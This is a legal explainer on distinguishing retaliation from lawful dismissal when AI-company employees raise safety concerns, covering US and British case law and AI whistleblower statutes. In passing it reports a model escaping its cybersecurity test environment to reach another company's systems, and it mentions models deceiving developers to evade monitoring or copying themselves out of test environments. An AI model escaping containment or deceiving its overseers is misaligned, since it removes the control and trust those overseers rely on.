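# How to tell retaliation for raising AI safety concerns from legitimate dismissal

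## What retaliation is and why it is hard to prove

In employment law, retaliation means punishing an employee for doing something they have a legal right to do, such as reporting a hazard or testifying to a regulator. It has become an issue at AI companies because some employees object to how the companies test, secure or release AI systems. Such an objection is safety dissent, whether the employee raises it inside or outside the company. Statutes protect only some safety dissent. A report is a protected disclosure when its content, its recipient and the employee's belief in it meet a statute's terms.

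Companies also dismiss dissenters for ordinary reasons, and from outside these dismissals can look identical to retaliation. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, it cited mishandled information, while a congressman viewed the dismissals as the firing of whistleblowers, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026). The employer's real reason determines whether a dismissal is retaliation or lawful. If the stated reason was not the real one, lawyers call it a pretext.

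### What an employer has to justify

Most American employment is "at will", meaning either side can end it at any time, for almost any reason or none. This is the default in 49 of the 50 states, according to *The State of Employment Law* by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The law forbids dismissal for certain reasons, including race and making a protected disclosure, but an at-will employer can legally dismiss someone over a petty grudge or a mistake. Unless a contract promises more, an employee who goes to court must prove that she was dismissed for a forbidden reason, not just that the dismissal was unfair.

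Unlike other states, Montana gives employees who cannot prove a retaliatory motive another way to challenge a dismissal. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Elements of wrongful discharge* (2023), a discharge is wrongful if it was retaliation for reporting a violation of public policy, or if the employee had finished probation and the employer lacked good cause.

In Britain, section 98 of the *Employment Rights Act* (1996) requires the employer to show the reason for a dismissal, or the principal reason if there were several. The employer must also show that the reason is of a kind that can justify dismissal: capability or qualifications, conduct, redundancy, a legal bar on the work, or "some other substantial reason". The tribunal then decides whether, given the employer's size and administrative resources, it was reasonable to treat that reason as sufficient.

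In *Kuzel v Roche* (2008), a Court of Appeal case, Dr Kuzel said that the drug company Roche had dismissed her for whistleblowing. Roche argued that the reason was misconduct or, alternatively, a broken relationship with a colleague and a broken agreement with her manager, who had lost all trust in her, according to theHRDIRECTOR's *Who has the burden of proof where dismissal reason is disputed?*. The tribunal accepted neither side's explanation. It attributed the dismissal to the manager's loss of temper, according to *Kuzel v Roche*, a summary by the law firm Thompsons. She still won on unfair dismissal, because Roche had not proved a fair reason. Out-Law quotes Lord Justice Mummery on the employer's reason: "He knows what it is. He must prove what it was." An at-will employee would lose on the same findings, because at-will employment allows dismissal in a temper.

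In Britain, an employee needs two years in the job to bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, or six months if the dismissal takes effect on or after 1 January 2027, according to the UK government's *Unfair dismissal rights*. The same change applies to the right to request written reasons for a dismissal. Dismissal for a protected disclosure is automatically unfair from the first day of employment, but that claim succeeds only if the disclosure was the reason or principal reason for the dismissal, so the case still depends on the employer's motive.

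### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator at an AI company tests models for dangerous behaviour before release. She writes to her manager and the head of research that an upcoming launch is unsafe because the tests are unfinished. The company launches on schedule. Seven weeks after her message, her manager dismisses her, citing "loss of trust" in the dismissal letter.

Several innocent explanations fit:

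- She showed restricted test results to a friend outside the company, and the manager did not want to describe a security breach in a letter.
- Her work had been careless for months, and the manager had decided to act before she objected to anything.
- Having lost the argument over the launch, she refused assigned work or abused her colleagues.
- The company was shrinking the evaluation team, and the manager picked a phrase that closed the conversation.
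- The manager sincerely believed a report that she had leaked something, and the report was wrong.
- The manager had never liked her. This one is innocent only in the narrow sense that it is not retaliation. It is lawful in an at-will state, and a British tribunal would probably find the dismissal unfair.

So do several retaliatory ones:

- The manager wanted to punish her for the message.
- The head of research expected her to object to the next launch too and wanted her gone first.
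- Executives feared that she would go to a regulator.
- After the message someone searched her files for a breach, and found one that the company would have forgiven in anybody else.

"Loss of trust" could describe nearly every item on both lists. More than one item may also be true at once, and statutes differ on how large a part the forbidden reason must have played in the decision.

### The four elements, and why the last is the hard one

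OSHA, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, investigates retaliation complaints under 25 federal statutes, and OSHA's *Elements of a Whistleblower Complaint* (2025) lists four elements common to them all:

1. The employee made a protected disclosure, or did something else the statute protects, such as refusing unsafe work.
2. Somebody who made or influenced the decision knew of it, or suspected it.
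3. The employer took an adverse action, meaning treatment that would discourage a reasonable employee from speaking up. Dismissal and demotion qualify, and so does blacklisting.
4. A causal link connects the disclosure to the adverse action.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for discrimination claims, lists only three elements of a retaliation claim in its 2016 guidance, and knowledge is not a separate one, according to the National Law Review's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission Issues Enforcement Guidance Retaliation*. Knowledge still matters, because a manager who did not know about a disclosure cannot have acted on it.

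If a statute covers the evaluator's message, she can easily show the first three elements, because she wrote to the people who had power over her job and they dismissed her. The employer can seriously dispute knowledge when the disclosure was anonymous or went straight to a regulator. Even then, the employee may not need the employer to admit that it knew. OSHA's manual for investigators gives the example of a complaint about the only lathe in a plant, made by the only lathe operator. An anonymous report about a safety test that two people ran would point to its author in much the same way.

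The causal link is harder to prove. Direct evidence would be a dismissal letter admitting that the employee was fired for the disclosure, and few managers with access to a lawyer will write one. An at-will employer does not have to give a reason. The more basic difficulty is that the dispute is about motive. The company must rely on its managers' testimony about why they acted, and they may have misjudged their motives or since revised their account to look better.

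The link between a disclosure and a dismissal nearly always has to be inferred. OSHA tells its investigators to look at how soon the dismissal followed the disclosure, whether the employer was hostile to the disclosure, whether it treated similar employees who kept quiet more leniently, and whether its explanations shifted or turned out to be false.

### The three steps of *McDonnell Douglas*

American courts consider such evidence in three steps, which the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, lost his job at a St. Louis aircraft manufacturer in a general layoff in 1964. He protested that his discharge and the company's hiring practices were racist, and he joined a "stall-in", a plan to block five access roads with parked cars during the morning rush hour. He pleaded guilty to obstructing traffic. When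 the company advertised for mechanics in 1965, he applied, and it rejected him, citing the protests. The Court designed the three steps to determine whether race was the real reason.

1. **A first showing.** The claimant proves a few facts that call for an explanation. For Green these were that he belonged to a racial minority, that he applied and was qualified, that the company rejected him, and that it went on looking for people with his qualifications.
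2. **A stated reason.** The employer offers evidence of a legitimate reason. At this stage it does not have to convince anyone. Green's part in the stall-in was enough.
3. **Proof of pretext.** The claimant gets a fair chance to show that the stated reason was a cover. The Court thought it especially relevant whether the company had kept or rehired white employees who had done something comparably serious to it.

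Courts have since applied this sequence to retaliation claims, with the claimant first showing the four elements, except where a statute sets a contributing-factor test. The burden of persuasion stays with the claimant throughout, and she must prove her case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that her account is more likely true than not.

Green's case resembles an AI dispute because his protest and his offence were the same act. He claimed both retaliation and race discrimination, but the lower courts held that unlawful protest was not protected, and he did not appeal that point. On the race claim, the Supreme Court said the company did not have to rehire a man who had deliberately broken the law against it, provided it applied that standard to every race alike. The justices also quoted an earlier ruling that "past loyalty may have a reasonable relationship to present and future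 trust". An employer may therefore legitimately consider trust, so the evaluator has to show that in her case it was a pretext for something else.

### When the court does not believe the employer

A claimant who convinces the jury that the manager's explanation is false may still lose. The Supreme Court decided this by five votes to four in *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993, reproduced by FindLaw), twenty years after *McDonnell Douglas*.

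Melvin Hicks, a Black shift commander at a Missouri halfway house, had a satisfactory record until new superiors arrived in January 1984. Within months they had suspended, reprimanded, demoted and discharged him. The trial judge found that the official reasons were not the real ones. Hicks was the only supervisor disciplined for what his subordinates did, his superiors had overlooked worse conduct by his co-workers, and his immediate boss had staged the quarrel that led to the discharge. The judge accepted that there had been a "crusade to terminate him", but ruled against Hicks because he had not proved that the crusade was racial rather than personal. An appeals court reversed, holding that a claimant who disproves every stated reason must win. The Supreme Court sided with the trial judge. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that the statute awards damages against employers who acted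 because of race, and that failing to prove a respectable reason does not establish that an employer did so.

Four justices objected that this rewarded employers for giving false evidence and left the claimant to disprove any conceivable reason a judge might find in the record, including reasons the employer had never put forward. Scalia replied that a company that loses a credibility contest about one employee's state of mind has not necessarily lied, and that the law has other penalties for perjury. The majority has the better argument about the statute's purpose, but the dissenters raised a reasonable concern about the practical burden. In the evaluator's case, she would have to answer the whole list of innocent explanations when the company had argued only one of them.

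Some appeals courts then required extra proof of the forbidden motive, even when the employee had proved that the employer's reason was false. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement in *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products, Inc.* (2000). Roger Reeves, aged 57, had worked for the company for 40 years when it dismissed him, saying he had kept inaccurate records of workers' attendance. He claimed age discrimination and presented evidence that this reason was false. The time clock often failed to scan cards, which explained most of the alleged errors. On the day of the dismissal, the director of manufacturing had also blamed him for not reporting a worker's absence on two days when Reeves was in hospital. A jury found for Reeves, an appeals court overturned the verdict, and the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's ruling.

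Justice O'Connor gave two grounds for letting a jury infer an unlawful motive from an employer's false explanation. Courts have long treated dishonesty about an important fact as evidence of guilt. The employer is also better placed than anyone to say why it acted, so once its explanation has failed, discrimination may well be the most likely one left. But the jury may decline to draw that inference, and in some cases a judge must prevent it, for instance where the record conclusively shows some other lawful reason. An employer can also lie to hide something embarrassing that has nothing to do with the claim.

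A made-up example shows why the inference is allowed but not automatic. Suppose managers give a false reason in nine out of ten retaliatory dismissals and in three out of ten lawful ones. Learning that a reason was false then triples the odds of retaliation. If the other evidence had put the chance of retaliation at one in five, it rises to about 43 per cent, and the evaluator loses. If the other evidence had put it at one in two, it rises to 75 per cent, and she wins. The result depends heavily on how often managers give false reasons for lawful dismissals. If a company softens every dismissal with a stock phrase, a false reason is little evidence that any particular dismissal was retaliatory.

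### The two errors

A court, board or regulator deciding on such evidence can miss retaliation or condemn a fair dismissal. In *McDonnell Douglas*, the U.S. Supreme Court said of hiring decisions that there are "societal as well as personal interests on both sides of this equation", and the same is true here.

The first error harms the evaluator most directly, because she loses salary and equity and her reputation suffers in a small field. It also harms her former colleagues, who have learned that objecting can get them fired. If she was right about the launch, it harms the people the unfinished tests would have protected as well.

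The second error, treating a legitimate dismissal as retaliation, harms both the company and the manager. The company pays damages or takes back someone it had good cause to dismiss, and the manager gets an undeserved reputation for punishing dissent. If the real reason for the dismissal was a leak, the error also weakens the protection of secrets that outsiders may also want kept, such as the details of a dangerous capability. And employees who expect to be dismissed for poor work learn that a well-timed safety complaint can protect them.

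Requiring less proof of retaliation means missing fewer real cases but wrongly judging more legitimate dismissals to be retaliation, and requiring more proof does the reverse. Reducing both errors takes better evidence of why the manager acted, and the company holds most of that evidence at the time of the dismissal.

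## Which safety objections the law protects

Employment law protects few of the disagreements that engineers at AI companies have about how to build and test models. If the evaluator in the invented case had told her manager that another benchmark would be more informative, she would have been expressing an ordinary disagreement about method. Her message that the launch was unsafe is safety dissent. Whether it is also a protected disclosure depends on where she works, what her job is, whom she told and what grounds she had. If no statute covers it, an at-will employer can lawfully dismiss her for sending it.

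The rules most likely to matter at an AI company are the general whistleblower laws of California and New York, California's SB 53 (a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models), and the British and EU rules. A bill before the US Senate, S. 1792, would add federal protection specifically for AI workers.

| Law | Who it covers | What the report must show | Who may receive it | Required belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
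| California, section 1102.5 | Employees | A violation of a statute, rule or regulation | Government agency; supervisor; colleague able to investigate or correct it | Reasonable cause |
| California, SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's duties | Attorney General; federal authority; supervisor; another covered employee able to investigate or correct it | Reasonable cause |
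| New York, section 740 | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | A violation, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisor; public body, normally after trying to notify the employer | Reasonable belief |
| S. 1792 (bill) | Employees and contractors, current and former | An AI-related breach of federal law, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse | Regulators; law enforcement; Congress; supervisor; colleague able to act | Reasonable belief |
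| Britain | Workers, including some contractors | Among other things, a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, or danger to anyone's health or safety | Employer; designated regulators; others on stricter conditions | Reasonable belief, including that the disclosure is in the public interest |
| EU directive | Workers, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and others with a work link | A breach of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Internal channel; public authority; the public in limited cases | Reasonable grounds to think it true and within the directive's scope |

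### Reports of lawbreaking in California

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code applies in every industry. According to the text on FindLaw, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation, but she does not have to be right about the law. The section also forbids retaliation by an employer who merely believes that she has made a disclosure or may make one. That would apply to executives who dismissed the evaluator because they feared she would report a violation to a regulator.

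The law does not protect contractors, nor does it protect employees who report a danger that breaks no law. Both exclusions matter at AI companies, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, because these companies often hire contractors to evaluate models and new AI risks are often not clear violations of the law.

A dismissed employee can also sue for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy, a claim that California's Supreme Court recognised in *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980). Tameny said the oil company had fired him for refusing to help fix petrol prices. The policy must be fundamental, benefit the public and have a basis in the constitution or a statute. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), the court also accepted regulations made under a statute. Green, a quality inspector, said he lost his job after objecting to the shipment of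 aircraft parts that had failed inspection, and the policy in his case came from federal aviation-safety rules. A model evaluator who objects to a release is in a similar position, but for most of the industry's history there were no comparable safety rules for AI models.

### SB 53 and catastrophic risk

SB 53 protects some safety objections by employees of "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large frontier developers and must also publish a safety framework and comply with it, among other duties. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI found that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to meet the computing threshold, and only OpenAI to meet both thresholds. SB 53 does not protect employees of companies below the computing threshold, however dangerous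 the model.

Any employee who reports a breach of these duties can rely on section 1102.5. SB 53 also protects a smaller group, called covered employees, when they report danger, even if nobody has broken a law. According to FindLaw, covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harmful theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), loss of control that causes injury or death, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

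The danger must come from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
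- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The people the law is supposed to protect may not be able to tell whether a risk meets this threshold. An evaluator may know that a model's refusals fail a third of the time, but not whether those failures would cause 40 casualties or 4,000. The Institute for Law & AI adds that hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents might not count, and that a cyberattack directed by a human falls outside the definition at any scale.

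It is also unclear which employees the law covers. A critique in Tech Policy Press calls the definition "quite narrow". The Institute for Law & AI thinks it probably covers most employees whose work relates to safety, and could cover anyone responsible for information security, but acknowledges that a court might limit it to a specialist team. The evaluator, who tests models for dangerous behaviour, would have a good argument for being covered on any of these readings, but an engineer who came across the same results by accident might not.

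Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Under the operative text on FindLaw, the company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports and responses at least quarterly with officers and directors, excluding any who are accused in the report. Good faith is enough to use the channel, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. An employee with a sincere but poorly grounded fear can therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if managers identify and punish her. The Institute for Law & AI expects that companies could often identify the person, since few people may have access to the channel, and notes that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them to try.

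### New York, Connecticut and Illinois

New York's general whistleblower law can cover a safety objection even when no law has been broken and no one has been hurt. New York State's *NY Whistleblower Law* (2025) sets out section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which protects an employee who reasonably believes that a practice poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The definition of employee in Justia's *2022 New York Laws* (2022) includes former employees and individual contractors. A ruling from the New York State Unified Court System recounts that, before a recent amendment, judges routinely dismissed claims when the violation did not endanger the public. Since 2022, either a violation or a danger has been enough. The state's separate law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower protections, according to the law firm Davis Polk, so that protection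 comes from section 740.

Two newer state laws follow California's more closely. Connecticut's took effect on 1 October 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). According to another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it bars frontier developers from any rule, policy or contract that lets them punish employees who handle catastrophic risks and have reasonable cause to believe the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. It also covers people who already count as whistleblowers under Connecticut law.

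Illinois enacted its law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The bill text from the Illinois General Assembly repeats most of SB 53's whistleblower section almost word for word and adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of those who can receive reports. But employees cannot sue under the new law. They would have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act, which the new law leaves in place.

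### Britain and the European Union

British law has protected reports of danger since 1999. Under Part IVA of the Employment Rights Act, information can qualify if the worker reasonably believes it tends to show that the health or safety of at least one person "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". The worker must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest.

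But the disclosure has to contain information. In *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that it must have enough specific factual content to be capable of showing the wrong or danger. "This launch is reckless" would probably not meet that requirement, but "we skipped four of the nine planned tests, including the one for help with pathogens" probably would. A worker who tells her employer has no further conditions to meet, but one who goes to a designated regulator must also reasonably believe that the allegation is substantially true. If she goes to a journalist, she must hold that same belief, must not be acting for personal gain, and must have acted reasonably in all the circumstances. In most cases, she must also have already reported the matter or have reason to fear punishment or a cover-up.

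The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers breaches of EU law in listed fields, including reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to happen. It has no general danger test. From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies the directive to infringements of that Act. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so reporting that a company has not properly assessed a risk can count as reporting a breach. The directive works through EU countries' national laws, which an employee in San Francisco could not normally use.

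### Harms that break no law

The main gap in protection is in American law, except in New York and for the few employees whom the frontier statutes cover. Many of the harms AI researchers fear would come from conduct that no statute yet forbids. A company can legally develop a model that might later escape control. It can also release a model after a week of testing when the evaluators wanted a month, unless it had bound itself to test for a month.

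In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They conclude that an employee who had warned the government beforehand would not clearly have been protected. SB 53 would have required her to link the warning to a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Even under New York's test, her protection would have been uncertain, because an intrusion into another company's computers is not obviously a danger to public health or safety.

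Concerns about more ordinary harms can also go unprotected. Sayidali and colleagues describe OpenAI's dismissal of a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Whatever the real reason, a chatbot's effect on children is not one of SB 53's catastrophic risks. In California, an employee who raises such concerns would generally need to disclose a violation of some other law to be protected.

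S. 1792, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would narrow the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties, and it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The U.S. Senate text protects reports of two things:

- An "AI violation" is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.
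- An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means.

The danger clause covers how the company responds to a danger, so an employee who reports a grave danger that the company is already handling well has not reported a violation. The bill sets no casualty threshold and no minimum amount of computing power. It is still pending. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Sayidali and colleagues consider the proposal's best chance of a vote.

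Two representatives released a competing House draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. It would protect employees and contractors who report AI-related violations of federal law, but would not separately protect reports of danger, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The law firm adds that the draft could displace the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws for three years. If that included the whistleblower section of California's SB 53, an evaluator in the state could lose her protection for reporting a catastrophic risk that broke no law.

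### Four objections near the boundary

Suppose a researcher circulates a memo predicting that the company will lose control of its models within two generations. Section 1102.5 does not cover the memo because it reports no violation. SB 53 names evasion of control as a catastrophic risk, but the danger must be specific and come from the company's activities. A forecast about AI in general would probably fail, while a memo reporting that a particular model had copied itself out of a test environment might succeed. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court interpreted similar words in the law protecting government employees by considering how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be. Most loss-of-control memos would describe a serious harm but have difficulty showing that it was likely or would happen soon.

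An evaluator who refuses to sign off an evaluation has not made a disclosure, but section 1102.5 has a separate clause for employees who refuse to take part in an activity that would result in a violation. A California appeals court held in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019) that the activity must actually be illegal, so an employee who refuses because of a reasonable mistake is not protected, although she would be if she had reported her concern instead. If the evaluator's signature would support a materially false public statement about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids, she has a strong case. If she only thinks the tests were too short, she may have refused a lawful instruction. New York's protection is broader. The state's notice on section 740 says it covers anyone who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" a practice that the employee reasonably believes is illegal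 or dangerous. Neither SB 53's whistleblower section nor S. 1792 mentions refusals, although a written explanation of one could be a disclosure.

A complaint that the company breached its published safety framework is the easiest of the four to protect in California, provided the company is a large frontier developer. SB 53 makes compliance with the framework a legal duty, so any employee can report a breach under section 1102.5 without estimating casualties. The evaluator's message would qualify if the company had promised in its framework to complete the tests before launch and she had reasonable cause to think it was breaking that promise. A framework that commits the company only to "appropriate" testing would give her much weaker grounds for alleging a breach. The complaint is less protected elsewhere. Illinois does not require frameworks until 2028. Among legal breaches, S. 1792 covers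 only those of federal law, so a complaint about a state-mandated framework would have to qualify under its danger clause.

The last example is a routine report that a safety researcher writes as part of her job. Courts applying some other American employment laws have held that an employee whose job is to report problems is protected only if she steps outside that role. Section 1102.5 instead protects disclosures "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", and section 740 has similar wording. SB 53 does not address the point directly, but it defines covered employees by their responsibility for risk, so it would protect very little if it excluded what they report in the course of that work. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that telling an employer about a violation it already knows of is still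 a disclosure under section 1102.5. A routine report must still show a violation or a sufficient danger, and most test results show neither.

### Punishment short of dismissal

Retaliation law also covers punishments short of dismissal. The EU directive's list includes demotion, a withheld promotion and a negative performance assessment, and British law forbids any "detriment" imposed because of a protected disclosure. For an AI researcher, losing access to computing power or unreleased models could do as much damage as a demotion. At companies whose shares have risen steeply, a threat to an employee's equity can matter more than all of these.

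In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity (equity they had already earned). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained such a provision and that he had signed.

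OpenAI backed down within days, telling former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and releasing them from the ban on criticism unless their agreement bound both sides. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, objecting to confidentiality agreements that stopped them from voicing concerns. Grassley wrote to Altman the same year about OpenAI's agreements, which he described as allegedly "illegally restrictive", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

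An ordinary retaliation claim would have fitted Kokotajlo's position badly, because such a claim depends on the employer having punished a disclosure, whereas OpenAI's terms penalised employees who had disclosed nothing but refused to promise silence. SB 53 addresses this more directly by banning contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. S. 1792 would prevent employees from waiving its rights by contract, and would extend protection to former employees and to the terms that apply after employment ends.

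Neither would give a departing researcher a general right to criticise the company in public. Both cover reports to officials and managers, but not to journalists or outside researchers. A company could comply with SB 53 and still offer an exit agreement that buys the researcher's silence towards everyone except regulators.

### How far protection should reach

The case for broader coverage is that insiders can see a danger before the law forbids it. Twenty-two organisations that endorsed S. 1792 argued that insiders' disclosures, "often about conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal", had given the public and policymakers the evidence to act. Legislatures usually forbid a practice only after someone has shown that it causes harm, so a law that protects only reports of violations gives the least protection to the earliest warnings about a new technology.

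However, writing about danger is a safety team's job. If the law protects every warning, nearly everyone on the team will make a protected disclosure in any given month, and a manager who dismisses any of them for poor work may have to defend the decision in court. Judges would hear arguments about whether an evaluation used enough samples. These problems are greatest where the law also puts a heavy burden of proof on the employer, as SB 53 does.

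To be protected, a report has to concern a substantial and specific danger, which excludes most disagreements over method and most general forecasts. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has protected government employees' reports of "substantial and specific" dangers for decades. The judge decides whether the employee's belief was reasonable and does not have to decide whether the model was safe. Showing that the report is protected establishes only the first of the four elements of retaliation, so the employee still has to connect her report to her dismissal.

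New York's standard looks better suited to AI companies than SB 53's catastrophic-risk threshold. Both require a specific danger and reasonable grounds for believing it exists, but under New York's standard an evaluator can safely tell her manager what the tests found without first estimating how many people could die.

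## How strong the link must be and who must prove it

Laws differ on how strong the link between a protected disclosure and a dismissal must be, and on which side loses if the evidence is unclear. These differences matter most when the company also had a real complaint about the employee.

Suppose the evaluator delivered three test reports a few days late in the six months before the launch. Her manager mentioned this in a review but gave no formal warning. The manager now says that "loss of trust" referred to the late reports.

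### But-for cause

A but-for cause is one without which the dismissal would not have happened. American courts usually require it unless a statute sets a different test. In *Univ. of Tex. Southwestern Med. Ctr. v. Nassar* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to apply the but-for test to retaliation claims under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on workplace discrimination. Dr Naiel Nassar, a physician at a medical school, said that the university had blocked his move to a hospital job because he had complained about a supervisor's bias. Congress had amended Title VII in 1991 to let employees win a discrimination claim by showing that bias was one of the employer's motives. The amendment listed race, colour, religion, sex and national origin but not retaliation, so the majority held that Nassar had to meet the stricter but-for test.

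Justice Kennedy, who wrote the majority opinion, also worried that a weak causation test would let employees about to be fired for poor work protect themselves by making an unfounded complaint.

A dismissal can have several but-for causes. If the manager would have tolerated either the late reports or the message alone, but not both, each is a but-for cause and the evaluator wins. She loses if the manager would probably have dismissed her for the late reports alone, even if the message made the decision easier.

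Title VII does not cover her message because it was about a model, not discrimination. Two of the state claims that might cover it are also fairly demanding. In California, a *Tameny* claim for wrongful discharge succeeds only if the protected act was a substantial motivating reason for the dismissal. New York's section 740 gives the employer a defence if it acted on grounds other than the disclosure. It has no rule for an employer that acted on both the disclosure and other grounds.

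### Britain's two tests

Suppose the late reports weighed more with the manager than the message did, but the evaluator would have kept her job if she had stayed silent. She would lose under Britain's "principal reason" test for whistleblowing dismissals, but win in an American court applying the but-for test. If the message was instead the manager's main reason, but the late reports would have been enough on their own, she would win in Britain and lose under the but-for test.

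In *Kuzel v Roche*, the Court of Appeal held that the employer must prove its reason for the dismissal in whistleblowing cases. An employee who says the real reason was whistleblowing must produce some evidence of it, but does not have to prove it. If the tribunal rejects the employer's reason, it may accept the employee's but does not have to. Dr Kuzel lost her whistleblowing claim this way. In *Ross v Eddie Stobart* (2013), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that employees who have not worked long enough to claim ordinary unfair dismissal must themselves prove that whistleblowing was the reason.

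British law requires a weaker link for harms short of dismissal. In *Fecitt v NHS Manchester* (2011), three nurses had reported that a colleague exaggerated his qualifications. Relations at their clinic broke down, and managers moved two of the nurses and stopped giving shifts to the third. The Court of Appeal held that an employer is liable if a disclosure materially influenced its treatment of the worker, meaning more than trivially. The employer must show why it acted. The nurses still lost, because the tribunal had accepted that the managers acted to end the feud and not because of the disclosures.

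Lord Justice Elias acknowledged that a whistleblower can, anomalously, have a harder case over a dismissal than over a demotion. He attributed this to Parliament's decision to put whistleblowing dismissals into the general law of unfair dismissal. In *Timis v Osipov* (2018), the Court of Appeal later let a dismissed whistleblower use the rules for lesser harms to sue the two directors responsible for his dismissal. The evaluator might likewise benefit from the weaker test by suing her manager personally.

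### Contributing factor and the same-decision defence

Congress took another approach in 1989, when it rewrote the law protecting federal employees. Until then, whistleblowers had to show that the disclosure was a "significant", "motivating", "substantial" or "predominant" factor in the decision. Congress considered that burden excessive, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*. The replacement has two steps:

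1. The employee proves by a preponderance of the evidence that the disclosure was a contributing factor, meaning that it played some part in the dismissal, alone or with other causes.
2. The employer then loses unless it proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Lawyers call this the same-decision defence. Clear and convincing evidence shows that something is highly probable, which is a stricter standard than a preponderance but weaker than the criminal one.

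The same-decision defence and the but-for test both depend on whether the company would have dismissed the evaluator if she had never sent the message. Under the but-for test, she has to prove that it probably would not have. Under the two-step test, she only has to prove the message played a part, and the company then has to prove that it very probably would have dismissed her anyway.

Suppose a judge puts the chance that the message played a part at 80 per cent, and the chance that the manager would have dismissed the employee anyway at 60 per cent. She loses under the but-for test, because there is at most a 40 per cent chance that the message made the difference. She wins under the two-step test, because she has proved that the message contributed and 60 per cent falls short of "highly probable". Courts do not, however, attach a percentage to that phrase.

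### From aviation to AI

AIR21, a federal aviation law of 2000, protects airline workers who report safety violations. They complain to the Department of Labor, which applies the two steps twice. It first uses them to decide whether to investigate. It cannot investigate unless the worker makes an initial showing that the report contributed to the dismissal, and it must drop the case if the employer can already prove the same-decision defence. After an investigation, the department applies the steps again to decide who wins.

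Congress borrowed AIR21's burdens of proof for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which it passed after the fraud at the energy company Enron. The act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud or breaches of securities law. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days, the employee can sue in federal court, where the act expressly applies the same burdens.

California adopted the test for section 1102.5 claims in 2003, in section 1102.6 of its Labor Code, but some courts kept using the three *McDonnell Douglas* steps for almost two decades. Justice Kruger's opinion for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022) ended this. Wallen Lawson looked after a paint manufacturer's products in hardware stores. According to Lawson, his supervisor ordered him to tint slow-selling paint to shades customers had not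 asked for, so that the store would have to sell it at a deep discount and the manufacturer would not have to buy it back. He made two anonymous complaints to the company's ethics hotline and told the supervisor he would not take part.

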